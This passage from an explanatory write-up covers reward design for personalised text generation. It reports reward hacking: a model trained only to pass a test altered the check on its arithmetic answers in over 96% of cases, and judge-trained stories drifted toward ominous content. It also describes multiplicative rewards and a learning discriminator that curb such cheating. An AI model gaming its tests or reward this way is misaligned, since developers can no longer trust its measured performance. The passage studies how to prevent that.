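Adding other goals to the reward can block known tricks, as the length penalty did for Liu and colleagues. But when the goals are added together, a gain in one can offset a loss in another. In the reward used by Liu, Bahja and colleagues, a story that ignored the requested plot lost about half of its content score. This lowered the total reward by at most 0.15, which a rise of 0.25 in the style score was enough to offset.

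Multiplying scores prevents this trade. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a reward for human-like output by 1 if the output is correct and by 0 if it is not. An email system could do the same with a check that the draft conveys the user's message and copies no long passages from her samples. A draft that accepted an invitation she meant to decline would score zero, however much it sounded like her.

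Damani and colleagues compared the two approaches on bug fixing and on an arithmetic task in which the model could cheat by changing the test of its answer. The choice made little difference on bug fixing, but multiplication discouraged cheating much better on the arithmetic task. Multiplication only helps if each factor is reliable, and a language model that checks whether an email says the right thing can also make mistakes that the model being trained will learn to exploit.

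### A discriminator that keeps learning

A fixed verifier makes the same mistakes throughout training. Damani and colleagues instead use a discriminator, a second model that learns to tell human outputs from the generator's and goes on learning as the generator changes. With D as the discriminator's probability that a person produced the output, the reward is

R = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × D

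If the generator adopts a trick that people rarely use, the discriminator learns to recognise it as a sign of machine output, and the reward for it falls.

On the arithmetic task, a model trained only to pass the test cheated more than 96% of the time, even with the strongest KL penalty that Damani and colleagues tried. With the discriminator, the rate was 1%. Cheating increased briefly around the 30th training step, then almost disappeared, probably because the discriminator had learned to associate it with the generator.

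In a second experiment, Damani and colleagues trained models to write stories that a language-model judge would prefer to human ones. Training on the judge's preferences alone made more than half of the stories ominous, compared with 10% of the human stories. Adding the discriminator kept the stories much closer to the human range and still raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as measured by a stronger judge than the one used in training.

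The method needs changes before it can help with personalization. Its discriminator separates human from machine output, so a generator could score well by sounding like people in general. Training the discriminator to reject other people's texts as well would encourage it to learn what is specific to the user. But Damani and colleagues had 25,000 human stories, and most users have far fewer texts. A discriminator could easily memorise a few hundred emails, and it would then reward repeating those emails rather than matching their style.

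Choosing the discriminator's input is also harder for style. When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the generated stories fluctuated during training. Damani and colleagues solved this by giving it short summaries of each story's plot, tone and style. Such summaries would discard the punctuation and function words that help identify an author. Cutting texts to equal length, or replacing content words as LambdaG does, might remove the distraction and keep more of the style, but Damani and colleagues didn't test either method.

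Even with these changes, training could remain unstable. Damani and colleagues reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. A developer would also still need a held-out verifier to measure progress, because the discriminator changes throughout training and a D of 0.6 does not mean the same thing at the end as it did at the beginning.
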